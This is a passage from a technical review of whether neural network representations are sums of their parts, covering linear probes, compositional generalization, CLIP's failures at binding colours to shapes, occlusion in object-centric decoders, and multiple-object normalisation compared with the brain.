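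2. The weights of a widest-margin probe point along the shortest line between the two classes. With the red square missing, this line runs from r(1,0), the red non-square, to some point a between the two non-red pictures. With the non-red square missing, it runs from r(0,0) to some point b between the two red pictures. Because the probe is the same, r(1,0) − a = b − r(0,0), and so a + b = r(1,0) + r(0,0).
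3. Now apply the probe for square. Both pictures on the right are non-squares and score −1 each, so a and b must also total −2. If either contained any share of a square, the total would be higher. Therefore a is r(0,0) and b is r(1,0), and the red probe points straight from the non-red non-square to the red one.
4. The same argument for squares gives a vector of the same length and direction. Turning red thus adds the same vector to both shapes. Since turning square leaves the red score unchanged, the vector for square is at right angles to the red probe, and so to the vector for red.

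Even when concepts add exactly, a probe can fail on a combination it wasn't trained on if the concept directions are not at right angles. Suppose red adds (2,0) and square adds (1,1), starting from (0,0). If we train a red probe without the non-red square, its dividing line falls where the first coordinate equals 1. The non-red square is at (1,1), exactly on that line, so the probe cannot classify it. When the sum is exact and the directions are at right angles, the result also holds in reverse, and probes trained on any valid set will be right on every combination and agree with one another.

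The requirement that all probes agree exactly is very strong, and the proof relies on it at every step. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest that future work could relax it. Accuracy alone would not guarantee additivity, since linear probes can be perfectly accurate on representations that are far from sums. The theorem also doesn't explain how the network would come to have such representations, since only the probes are trained.

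Real image models partly meet the condition. Uselis and colleagues measured CLIP, SigLIP (a similar image-text family) and DINO, which learns from images alone. The models' R² scores, given in the previous section, were higher than an untrained network's but well short of 1. The average cosine between vectors for different concepts was 0.09–0.12, where right angles would give 0. Low cosines alone are weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. But the untrained network's average was 0.32, so training did reduce the overlap.

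They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations held out of training. On all three datasets, models whose representations were closer to sums tended to score higher. The theory predicts this, although better models might improve on both measures for other reasons.

### What an additive readout can never learn

A readout, such as a probe, computes the answer from a representation. Even if the representation of two parts x and y is a perfect sum, a linear readout can only output one number for x plus one number for y. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) work out which tasks this rules out.

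An additive readout cannot tell whether two items belong to the same group. Its output f is the sum of one number for the first item and one for the second. Suppose A and B are in one group and D and E in another, and f should be positive for pairs from the same group and negative for mixed pairs. Then f(A,B) + f(D,E) must be positive and f(A,E) + f(D,B) must be negative. But both totals add up the same four numbers, those for A and D as first items and for B and E as second items, so they are always equal. An additive readout can rank items, however. To tell whether A is bigger than B, it can use A's size as the first number and minus B's size as the second.

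A network can avoid this limit on its training data by representing combinations of parts as well as the parts themselves. Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernel models, in which the representation stays fixed and only the linear readout learns. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They prove that such a model can fit any training data if its representation encodes combinations, but that its output for a new input is always a sum of numbers, one for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. A new pair did not occur in training, so the output for it is again a sum of one number per item. A model can therefore fit every training pair in the grouping task and still be unable to infer that A goes with C from the fact that A goes with B and B goes with C.

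A sum can do more when the input has three parts, such as a context and two features. In one task, the context determines which feature gives the right answer. The model can assign a number to each pairing of the context with a feature, set the number for the irrelevant feature to zero, and add the two. This works on new pairs of features as long as each feature has already appeared in each context.

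Training may not find the right answer even when the model can represent it. In one example, the task is to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and the training data contains every pair that includes a zero. The model ties part of each training answer to the specific pair, so that part is missing when the pair is new. With the representation in this example, the formula gives two-thirds of the correct value for new pairs, so 3 + 2 comes out as about 3.3. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

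Three kinds of deep image network trained on pairs of pictures showed the same shrinkage. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. The networks relied on the context and did worse than chance on new combinations. These experiments covered only tasks that sums of this kind can solve, so they don't show that deep networks share the kernel models' limits on other tasks. A network that changes its representation during training might be able to learn the grouping task.

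### How varied the training data must be

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) measured when sums appear in image networks trained from scratch. Each picture showed one object, and the network had to name two of its attributes, such as digit and colour. They controlled how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. They chose the version of each network that did best on the test combinations, so the scores are a best case.

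Each attribute had three values, and the training data paired each value with two of its three possible partners. Accuracy was close to 100% on combinations seen in training, but on new combinations, accuracy for handwritten digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy for at least one attribute fell by only 3–17%.

Quadrupling the number of images without adding combinations still left accuracy drops of 60–80% on new combinations. This is not very surprising, because each value appeared with only one partner. If every 3 is green, the network can identify the digit from its colour, and adding more green 3s doesn't change that. Better evidence that variety helps comes from experiments that increased the number of values while keeping the dataset the same size, which raised accuracy on new combinations.

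As the share of combinations in training grew, the attributes became linearly readable well before the representations became additive. Below about 10%, even probes trained on all combinations recovered the attributes with less than 80% accuracy. Between about 25% and 75%, these probes were fully accurate, but the representations were only beginning to resemble sums, and the networks named 60–80% of attributes correctly on new combinations. Above 75%, sums explained more than 80% of the variance, the vectors for different attributes were nearly at right angles, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

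Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representations are exact sums, and the part vectors are otherwise independent of one another, a classifier needs to see only two combinations per value to handle the rest, because the representations of those combinations determine all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough. But the networks developed nearly additive representations only after training on more than 75% of the combinations, which limits how much training data additivity can save.

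Pretraining on large datasets helps somewhat. When the researchers tried the two-combination method on CLIP, DINOv2 and other pretrained models, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was right every time.

The results in this section depend on similar conditions. The parts have to vary independently or nearly so, as the five hidden processes do. The data that Shai and colleagues generated also covered the combinations widely, because independent processes eventually produce every token. Natural data has many more gaps. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They give "melted apple" and "tiny seat" as examples of rare or absent pairings.

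The other condition is that there is only one object, or in factual recall only one subject and one relation, so the list of parts is enough to tell which ones belong together.

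## Can a sum tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere?

With two objects in a picture, a list of the concepts present no longer determines the scene. Suppose a network has one fixed vector v for each concept and adds them up. Its representations of the two scenes in the question are:

- red cube, blue sphere: v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere)
- blue cube, red sphere: v(blue) + v(cube) + v(red) + v(sphere)

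Both sums contain the same four vectors, for red, blue, cube and sphere, so they are equal. No probe can use the sum to tell the scenes apart, because its input is the same in both cases. Researchers call such a representation a bag of concepts, or a bag of words when the input is text. It lacks binding, the information about which colour goes with which shape.

A sum can still work if its parts are whole objects. Write u(red cube) for the vector of a red cube. The scenes are now u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) and u(blue cube) + u(red sphere), and the difference between them is

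u(red cube) − u(red sphere) − u(blue cube) + u(blue sphere)

This is the interaction term for a single object that varies in colour and shape. A sum of objects therefore distinguishes the two scenes only if the objects themselves are not sums of their colours and shapes. For example, we can relabel the small grid from the first section so that a red cube is (1,3), a red sphere (2,0), a blue cube (0,1) and a blue sphere (0,0). The two scenes are then (1,3) and (2,1), and they differ by (−1,2), the interaction term of that grid. (Separate vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right" would also make the sums differ, which is the idea behind role-filler codes.)

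### CLIP as a bag of words

CLIP scores an image against a caption by the cosine similarity of their vectors, so binding is easy to test by comparing the correct caption's score with that of a caption that arranges the same words differently. *Winoground* (2022) did this with pairs of captions and an image for each. On one subset, people chose the right image for both captions 93% of the time. CLIP did so 4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

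Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test from annotated photographs, with choices such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that CLIP's weakness comes from its training task, which is matching images to captions. They found that most models matched nearly as well after the words of every caption were shuffled. If a model can match captions without using word order, training it on matching does little to teach it binding.

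*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested CLIP on images of computer-generated solids, with five labels to choose from. When the image contained a single object, CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time on the test combinations. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". Accuracy on such two-object images was 27% and 31% for the two larger groups of combinations, and 7% for a group with only two combinations. A model that treated the image as a bag of concepts would score about 33%, because it could not distinguish the correct label from those two wrong ones. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 87% on the combinations used for training but 0.25% on new ones, so it had apparently memorised the objects one by one.

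All these tests compare an image with a text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh examined the image vectors and text vectors separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to name its colour or other attribute in scenes with two objects. The probes were right 95–99% of the time on images and 99–100% on text. On the same datasets, CLIP did little better than chance at choosing between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped (50–58%).

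The paper compares the probes with random guessing, which is right 12% of the time with eight attributes. A fairer baseline is 50%, because a probe can tell from a bag of concepts which two colours are present and only has to guess between them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without associating them with objects, and probes on these still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP clearly does better, but by a smaller margin than it does over random guessing.

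They then trained a single matrix using captions with swapped attributes and multiplied every caption vector by it, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy in choosing the right caption for new scenes of coloured solids rose from 58% to 95%. They conclude that both encoders represent binding and that the two representations are merely misaligned. On Yuksekgonul and colleagues' photographs, accuracy rose only from 63% to 69%.

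The success on coloured solids could also have a simpler explanation. The solids come in only 24 combinations of colour and shape, while each vector has 768 numbers. If the 24 caption vectors are linearly independent, a single matrix can send each one to any target. The matrix could then match the two encoders object by object, even if neither had a general rule for combining colour with shape.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training could not fully solve the problem. They set out to prove that no space of this kind that scores matches by cosine similarity can correctly represent both the basic content of images and the binding of attributes. The proof starts by finding the vector for a two-object image that is as similar as possible to the vectors for those objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. That vector is the sum of the two objects'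 vectors, scaled to length one.

But to recognise the objects, CLIP only has to score their captions above other captions, so it doesn't need the best possible vector. The sixteen pictures in the section on measurement showed that a vector can be very close to a sum and still contain the pairing in a small extra component. Uselis and colleagues also later trained networks that recognise both concepts and whole objects by cosine similarity, which is further evidence against a necessary trade-off.

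### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues studied how CLIP stores the binding that probes can read. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the representations of all scenes containing it, then tested whether the representation of a two-object scene is the sum of its objects' vectors. They also tested sums of concept vectors, estimated the same way. The images showed pairs of coloured animals, and the captions had the form "a red cube and a blue sphere".

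| Share of variance explained (R²) | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

The lower figure in each pair comes from using one vector per part, and the higher from using separate vectors for the two positions in the scene. With position-specific vectors, the sum of objects was also closest to the right scene for 97% of captions and 93% of images, compared with 42% and 25% in untrained networks. This is better evidence of binding than R², because the sum has to be closer to the correct scene than to the one with the colours swapped.

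Treating each scene as a sum of its objects simplifies the description substantially. Twelve colours and eight species give 96 kinds of animal, which combine into 7,392 scenes, yet 96 vectors explain three-quarters of the variance among thousands of images. DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, had slightly higher scores (0.78 and 0.86), so this structure can arise without captions. In images of three coloured solids, R² for CLIP was 0.72, and it was slightly lower still when the solids partly hid one another.

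The paper concludes that a bag of concepts explains up to 71% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors. This seems too generous, because the 71% depends on separate vectors for red in the first position and red in the second. A sum of such vectors changes when the two objects exchange colours, so it is not the kind of bag that makes binding impossible. With one vector per concept, the sum explains 30%, less than half of what the sum of objects explains. For captions, one vector per concept explains 83%, and using separate vectors for each position makes almost no difference.

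### Removing the concepts

As the section on measurement described, new probes could still recognise whole objects, but not single concepts, after Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's caption vectors. The images gave a similar result, and subtracting the object vectors removed both:

| Probe accuracy, CLIP images | Concepts | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 94% | 96% |
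| After subtracting concept vectors | 5% | 85% |
| After subtracting object vectors | 2% | 1% |

Subtracting the best sum of concepts leaves a remainder in which a probe can detect a red cube but not red. On the small grid, the remainder is +I/4 for the red cube and −I/4 for the red sphere, where I is the interaction term. A linear probe for red would have to give a high score to both a vector and its opposite, which is impossible. On a larger grid, the remainders for the red objects still average to zero, but each object can have its own remainder, which a probe can learn to recognise.

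The method is almost guaranteed to remove the concepts, because a linear probe depends mainly on the difference between the average vector with a concept and the average without it, and subtracting averages removes most of this difference. In an untrained image encoder, concept accuracy similarly fell from 76% to 6%, while object accuracy fell only from 71% to 66%. CLIP's result on the object test is more informative. After the subtraction, 85% of scenes still pass, so the binding does not depend on the sum of concepts.

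As a control, the researchers subtracted the vectors of the wrong concepts or objects, and accuracy mostly stayed high. But in the untrained text encoder, subtracting the wrong objects raised object accuracy from 60% to 93%, probably because each object always had the same wrong object as its substitute, so the subtracted vector identified the right one. If so, this control added information and can't show how much damage subtraction does by itself.

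### Swapping one object for another

In the swap test from the section on measurement, replacing one object's vector with another's often failed in CLIP when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape. Uselis and colleagues found the same with captions, a larger CLIP model and DINO. The table shows how often the real scene nearest to the edited vector was the intended one. The solids come from CLEVR, a standard set of computer-generated scenes.

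| Intended scene is the nearest | Average vectors, nothing shared | Average vectors, shared | Single-object vectors, nothing shared | Single-object vectors, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, captions | 99% | 73% | 96% | 10% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, solids | 100% | 38% | 97% | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, solids | 98% | 10% | 98% | 5% |
| DINO, solids | 89% | 30% | 86% | 13% |

The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, does worse than the smaller one on shared attributes, so the failure is not simply a weakness of small models. With eight colours and three shapes, 240 of the 576 ordered pairs of solids share a colour or shape. The problem does not arise in the animal images, because the two animals always differ in both colour and species.

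Uselis and colleagues suggest that the vectors of similar objects overlap, which makes it hard to remove one object without affecting the other. This could happen if, for example, one activation is 1 when anything in the scene is red and 0 otherwise. For a red cube and a red sphere it is 1, although adding the two objects' values would give 2. Editing the activation to replace the red cube with a blue one subtracts 1 and adds 0, which leaves 0, but the correct value is still 1 because the sphere is red. An edit at half strength would leave 0.5, which is closer. Consistent with this, Uselis and colleagues found that weaker edits often worked better when the objects shared an attribute.

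On this account, the objects interact. Any part of a vector that represents "some red is present" cannot be a sum over objects, because a second red object adds nothing to it. The sum therefore works well for scenes without repeated attributes and fails on the others, even though it explains most of the variance overall.

The measured failure rate also depends on how one checks the edit. For DINO on the solids, linear probes applied to the edited vector detected the intended objects 95% of the time even when the objects shared an attribute, but the edited vector was closest to the intended scene in only 30% of cases. An edited vector can be on the right side of every probe's dividing line and still be closer to a different scene.

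### Is there a rule for building objects?

A network could represent binding by learning a separate vector for every object it encounters, which would be enough for the edits and probes above. It could instead use a rule to compute each object's vector from its colour and shape, which would also work for new objects.

Uselis and colleagues looked for such a rule in CLIP by training a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from only a list of each object's colour and shape. They left some objects out of the training and tested the network on scenes made up entirely of those objects. They scored its predictions with linear probes trained on real CLIP vectors. If CLIP had a simple rule for combining colour and shape, the small network should have been able to learn it from the other objects.

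The best predictions for CLIP's image vectors let the probes recognise the concepts in 97% of scenes but the objects in only 17%. For DINOv2 the figures were 100% and 10%, and for CLIP's text encoder 100% and 21%. Wider networks and more training objects did not bring object recognition above 20% for any image encoder. These figures are, if anything, too high, because the best settings were chosen using the test results. Two other prediction methods, based on decision trees, did no better.

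They then tried three explicit formulas, or probes, for the vector of a scene. For a red cube followed by a blue sphere, these are:

- additive: u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere)
- per-object products: the same sum, plus v₁(red) · v₁(cube) + v₂(blue) · v₂(sphere)
- global product: the same sum, plus v₁(red) · v₁(cube) · v₂(blue) · v₂(sphere)

The dots mean that the vectors are multiplied entry by entry, and the subscripts mark the first and second object. Training adjusts the u and v vectors to fit the network's representations.

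Products can represent binding because the product of two numbers is positive when their signs match and negative when they differ. Suppose each v vector is a single number, with red = 1, blue = −1, cube = 1 and sphere = −1 in both positions. The products for a red cube and a blue sphere add up to 1 + 1 = 2, while those for a blue cube and a red sphere add up to −1 − 1 = −2. If green is 0.5, a green cube contributes 0.5 even if it never appeared in training. The rule therefore covers every combination with only one extra vector per concept and position.

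Multiplication ignores order, as addition does, so without the subscripts the global product would be the same for both scenes. The additive probe has no subscripts, so the comparison changes both the operation and the use of position. A position-specific additive probe would have been a useful further baseline, though it probably would not have closed the gap, since the networks were trained to recognise which objects are present, regardless of order.

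These formulas worked well for networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch. Like CLIP, each network had two encoders. One took scenes of up to two objects, given as lists of symbols instead of images, and the other took queries that named a single concept or a whole object. The researchers varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training and tested the networks on scenes containing only objects left out of training.

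With 400 possible objects, the networks had to be trained on about half of them before they reliably recognised new ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, object recognition jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in training grew from 30% to 40%. Recognising the concepts in new objects took much less data.

All three formulas predicted concepts well when fitted to the successful networks, but the additive one failed on new objects. Both kinds of product worked much better, and the global product did best. Among about 500 networks trained with different settings, those that recognised more new objects tended to fit the global product more closely. The results were similar when the networks received noisy images of coloured squares with coloured borders.

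The same formula failed on CLIP and DINOv2. It predicted which concepts a scene contained, but its accuracy at recognising new objects stayed near zero. Uselis and colleagues infer that these models have a different, complicated mapping for each combination of concepts. They suggest that this is why CLIP's image and text encoders disagree about binding, since encoders that memorise objects separately would not be expected to agree about an object that neither has learned. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its failure cannot lead to the same disagreement.

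The experiments show that a network can represent binding in a single vector and extend it to new objects, but they don't establish which difference from CLIP is responsible. The smaller networks were trained on every concept in many different combinations, with swapped-attribute objects as explicit wrong answers. CLIP's web captions rarely offer this contrast. The number of objects also differs. The tests on CLIP's images used 24 solids or 96 animals, and even the successful networks needed more coverage when there were few possible objects. CLIP may also have a binding rule that is too complicated for a small network to find from a few dozen examples. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that they call the mapping "complicated" relative to the methods they used to approximate it.

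### Beyond pairs of synthetic objects

All these scenes are artificial, because the tests require every combination of attributes and no collection of photographs provides that. As a partial check, Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to produce 625 realistic product photographs, each with two objects, such as a striped mug and a floral chair. The sum of object vectors was closest to the right image 54% of the time, against 0.16% for guessing. The sum picked the right image 81% of the time when the alternatives were one image with the patterns swapped and two random ones. A bag of concepts that always rejected the random images would score 50%. Edits led to the intended image in 68% of cases. The structure is therefore present in more natural images, but much less exact than in the artificial scenes.

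Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, using more crowded scenes. Each image contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, drawn from eight of each. They measured binding in bits. Specifying which of the 64 possible objects are present takes 39.9 bits. Of these, 7.0 specify only which colours and shapes appear, and the remaining 32.9 measure binding, meaning which colours go with which shapes.

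From the single summary vector that DINOv2 produces for an image, linear probes recovered 0.8% of this binding information. Quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of activations, recovered 38%, and a four-layer network recovered 42%. In most two-object scenes, by contrast, linear probes recognised whole objects. If the summary vector were an exact sum of 64 linearly independent object vectors, a linear probe could detect each one. Either the vector is not such a sum in these more crowded images, or other variation, such as the objects' random positions, hides the sum. The first explanation would fit the failed edits, because each colour in these images belongs to three objects on average.

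Huang and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that DINOv2 treats every combination separately. They built a quadratic probe for "red square" from one set of weights for red and another for square, and reused the red weights for every other red object. This probe had a sixth as many parameters as the unrestricted one but still recovered 15.5 bits about the objects, compared with 17.9 for the unrestricted probe. Reusing weights would work much less well if the vectors for a red square and a red circle had nothing in common. But this result is not direct evidence of a rule that extends to new objects, because all 64 objects could appear in the probe's training images.

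Besides the summary vector, these image models produce a separate vector for each square patch of the image. A probe that could select which patches to read recovered 94% of the binding information. This is not very surprising, since the vector for a patch that covers one object can encode that object's colour and shape without mixing them with another's. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that patch vectors also indicate which patches belong together. A quadratic probe correctly identified whether two patches in a photograph came from the same object 90% of the time in DINOv2 and 83% in CLIP, compared with 73% for labelling every pair "different". In both models, this information peaked before the final layer.

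Vision-language models that answer questions about images usually receive all the patch vectors, so the limits of CLIP's summary vector do not automatically apply to them. But Huang and colleagues note that these models still assign features to the wrong objects, and do so more often when more objects share features.

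## What happens when objects hide or crowd one another?

In most of the scenes so far, the objects stood side by side. When one object covers part of another, even the image stops being a sum of its objects, before any network has processed it. Each pixel shows the front object or the one behind it, never the two added together. If A and B are the brightnesses that two objects would each give a pixel, the pixel's brightness is

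x = m·A + (1 − m)·B

The mask m is 1 where A is visible and 0 where B is. It depends on both objects, because it depends on where each one is and which is closer to the camera. For example, take a pixel with a background brightness of 0, and let A (brightness 3) stand in front of B (brightness 5):

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 5 |
| A present | 3 | 3 |

With both objects present, the sum predicts 8, so the interaction term is 3 − 8 = −5, which cancels what B adds on its own. At pixels where the objects don't overlap, the interaction term is zero.

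### Why separate pictures do not add up

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders, which are networks that draw an image from a description of a scene. An additive decoder draws one picture per object, using only that object's description, and adds the pictures together:

image = f₁(description of A) + f₂(description of B)

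In an additive decoder, A's picture f₁ stays the same when B moves. In a real scene, B hides part of A when it moves in front, so those pixels change even though A has not moved. The additive decoder instead shows both objects where they overlap, like a double exposure. B's picture could include negative values to cancel A, but the right values depend on A's brightness and position, which B's description does not contain.

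The paper's results also cover images that become sums after a known, reversible change to the pixel values. For example, coloured filters in front of a lamp each let through a fraction of the light, so the fractions multiply and their logarithms add. No such change works for opaque objects. In the table above, the pixel has the same value for A alone and for A in front of B, and those two values would stay equal after any such change. If the new values were sums, B would have to contribute zero whether or not A is present, but B alone looks different from the background.

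Giving up additivity has a drawback. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training an additive decoder to reproduce images separates the descriptions of the objects and lets the decoder draw combinations it was never trained on. For example, it can draw two balls that are both high up even if at least one was low in every training image. In their simulations, a non-additive decoder failed to separate the objects or draw the new combinations.

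Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, prove a related result for images in which each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. Occlusion meets this condition except at the edges of objects. As A's edge moves across a pixel, the pixel changes from A's brightness to B's, and during the change it depends on both. These edge pixels account for the whole difference between occlusion and a sum, because Lachapelle and colleagues show that a smooth decoder without any such pixels is always additive.

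Even when images are additive, the encoder, which turns an image into a representation, can fail to recover objects that appear in new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues found that this happened even when the decoder drew those combinations correctly. To fix this, they mixed object representations from different images, had the decoder draw the result, and penalised the encoder when it did not recover the mixture.

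Many object-centric models, which represent each object in an image by its own vector, use masks to handle occlusion. From each object's vector, the decoder computes a picture and a score for every pixel. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight of A at a pixel = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two objects' scores at that pixel. If a is 4 and b is 1, A receives 95% of the weight. If B then moves to the front and its score rises to 7, A's weight falls to 5%, even though A's own vector has not changed. Lachapelle and colleagues identify this division by a shared total as the reason such decoders are not additive.

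In these models, the objects interact only when the decoder draws the image, and their vectors can remain separate. Occlusion therefore doesn't force a representation to be non-additive. An encoder that could work out the complete objects from their visible parts could represent the scene as the sum of their vectors.

### How much of this reaches the representation?

If A hides B completely, no network that takes a single image as input can represent the two additively, however well it is trained, unless B never affects its representation. The image is identical to one without B, so the network gives both the same representation, r(1,1) = r(1,0). The interaction term is then r(0,0) − r(0,1), the exact opposite of the change that B causes on its own. A probe can only infer B's presence from the rest of the scene.

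When objects are only partly hidden, the answer depends on the network. In their study of binding, Uselis and colleagues repeated the test of whether a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors on images of three coloured solids, with and without occlusion:

| CLIP, three solids | No occlusion | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| R², sum of concepts | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| R², sum of objects | 0.72 | 0.70 |
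| Probe accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| Correct scene is the nearest | 76% | 65% |

Occlusion hardly changes R² or probe accuracy, but retrieval errors rise from 24% to 35%. One would expect this pattern from a small interaction that points towards other scenes in the dataset. It could also come from ordinary variation between images in how much of each object is visible, which one average vector cannot reflect. Uselis and colleagues relate the increase in errors to earlier findings that binding gets worse as the number of objects grows, but all the scenes contain three objects, so this can't explain the difference between the two columns.

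The 91% figure is weak evidence that probes work on hidden objects. As in the tests with two objects, the researchers seem to have applied the probes to sums of object vectors rather than to the vectors of the actual images. The figure is also an average over all the scenes, so the probes could still fail on the few objects that are mostly covered. A more direct test would train a probe on fully visible objects, then gradually cover one of them and record when the probe fails. None of the experiments in this section did this.

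The same researchers trained networks from scratch on noisy pictures of squares, and in some pictures the squares overlapped. The results resembled those for lists of symbols, so overlap doesn't seem to prevent a network from learning a general rule for binding.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared networks with human vision. People find it hard to pick out a square that partly covers a disc among displays with the same two shapes side by side, which suggests that they see complete shapes in both cases. They find it much easier to spot an equivalent difference between flat shapes that does not look like occlusion. If a network represented these displays as sums of complete shapes, covering part of the disc would likewise change the representation very little. The researchers measured this with an index,

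(d₂ − d₁) ÷ (d₂ + d₁)

where d₁ is the distance between the representations of the displays with and without occlusion, and d₂ is the distance for the equivalent flat difference. The index is positive for humans. For VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, it was negative at every layer, although it approached zero in the later ones. The same was true when the only change was which of the two shapes was in front. Four other image classifiers also failed both tests.

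Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the comparison to 32 networks that varied in design and training data. Among the designs compared, some networks had a positive index, but none came close to the human level. The displays are simple drawings, unlike the photographs in the training data, so the networks might handle occlusion better in natural scenes. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that image classifiers generally fill in hidden parts and then add up complete objects.

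### Averages instead of sums

Objects can affect one another's representations even when they don't overlap. In the parts of the monkey brain that recognise objects, a neuron's response to two objects together is usually close to the average of its responses to each alone. Neuroscientists call this multiple-object normalisation. It prevents responses from growing without limit as a scene becomes more crowded.

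The usual test plots the response to a group of objects against the sum of the responses to its members. A slope of 1 means the responses add, while averaging gives a slope of 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets. In a late layer of VGG-16, Jacob and colleagues measured slopes of 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets. The slopes fell towards the averaging values from earlier to later layers. An earlier study of monkey neurons found a slope of about 0.55 for pairs.

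Rajesh and colleagues report normalisation in all 32 of their networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. But they count normalisation as present whenever its score is positive, so this does not show that every slope was close to 0.5.

An untrained VGG-16 had a slope of 0.5, exactly what averaging predicts, but Jacob and colleagues found that it responded to all images in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.98 between the activations for different images. If two objects each produce a response of 10 and so does the pair, the response to the pair is half the sum of the individual responses. A response shared by all images can also make an exactly additive unit seem to average. A unit that outputs 10 for a blank image and 1 more for each object gives 11 for a single object and 12 for a pair. Since 12 is about 0.55 times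 the sum of 11 and 11, the unit resembles a monkey neuron in this measure, even though the objects' effects on it do not interact.

A layer's average slope can hide large differences between its units. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (Mocz, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) compared brain scans of ten people with the later layers of five image classifiers, using pairs of objects such as a bicycle and a guitar. In 8 of the 15 layers, the average slope did not differ significantly from that in the human brain. But only 5–35% of a layer's units had slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75% of the small brain regions the scanner measured. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each region pools millions of neurons, which would bring the regions' slopes closer together even if individual neurons varied widely.

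Mocz and colleagues also compared whole patterns of activation. In the brain, the average of the two single-object patterns predicted the pattern for a pair as well as the noise in the scans allowed. In the network, the average correlated with the pair at above 0.8 in every layer, but only one layer matched the brain. Correlation ignores scale, so this test cannot tell an average from a sum, and in most layers neither fully predicted the pair. They conclude that the objects interact. But a large constant response to every image could lower the correlation even without interaction, so subtracting the response to a blank image would make the test more convincing.

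### Editing a network that averages

If the number of objects never changes, averaging their representations is additive. A network that averages represents a pair as ½s(A) + ½s(B), where s(A) is the representation of A alone. Each object therefore contributes a fixed vector, half of its single-object vector. Replacing A with C adds ½s(C) − ½s(A), whatever B is. In scenes with three objects, each contributes a third of its single-object vector.

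Additivity fails when the number of objects changes. Adding B to a scene that contains only A changes the representation from s(A) to ½s(A) + ½s(B). The difference is ½s(B) − ½s(A), which depends on A, so no fixed vector can represent adding B. An edit that works on pairs is also 1.5 times as strong as it should be for triplets, and an edit made from single-object vectors is twice as strong as it should be for pairs.

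Twice the right strength can be enough to produce the wrong scene. Suppose a network averages its objects, and each object's vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector. For a red cube and a red sphere, the representation is

red + ½cube + ½sphere

To turn the cube blue, we subtract the single-object vector for a red cube, red + cube, and add the one for a blue cube, blue + cube. The result is

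blue + ½cube + ½sphere

This is exactly the representation of a blue cube and a blue sphere, so the edit has recoloured both objects. If the sphere had been green, the edit would still have been too strong. But if the vectors had equal length and were at right angles, the result would have had the highest cosine similarity with scenes of the intended colours and shapes.

Averaging might therefore explain part of a result from the previous section. When Uselis and colleagues edited CLIP's vectors for two solids using vectors from single-object images, the edits usually worked unless the solids shared a colour or shape. Linear probes show a similar pattern:

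| Probes detect the intended objects, CLIP | Nothing shared | Attribute shared |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors averaged over two-object scenes | 98% | 77% |
| Vectors from single-object images | 86% | 25% |

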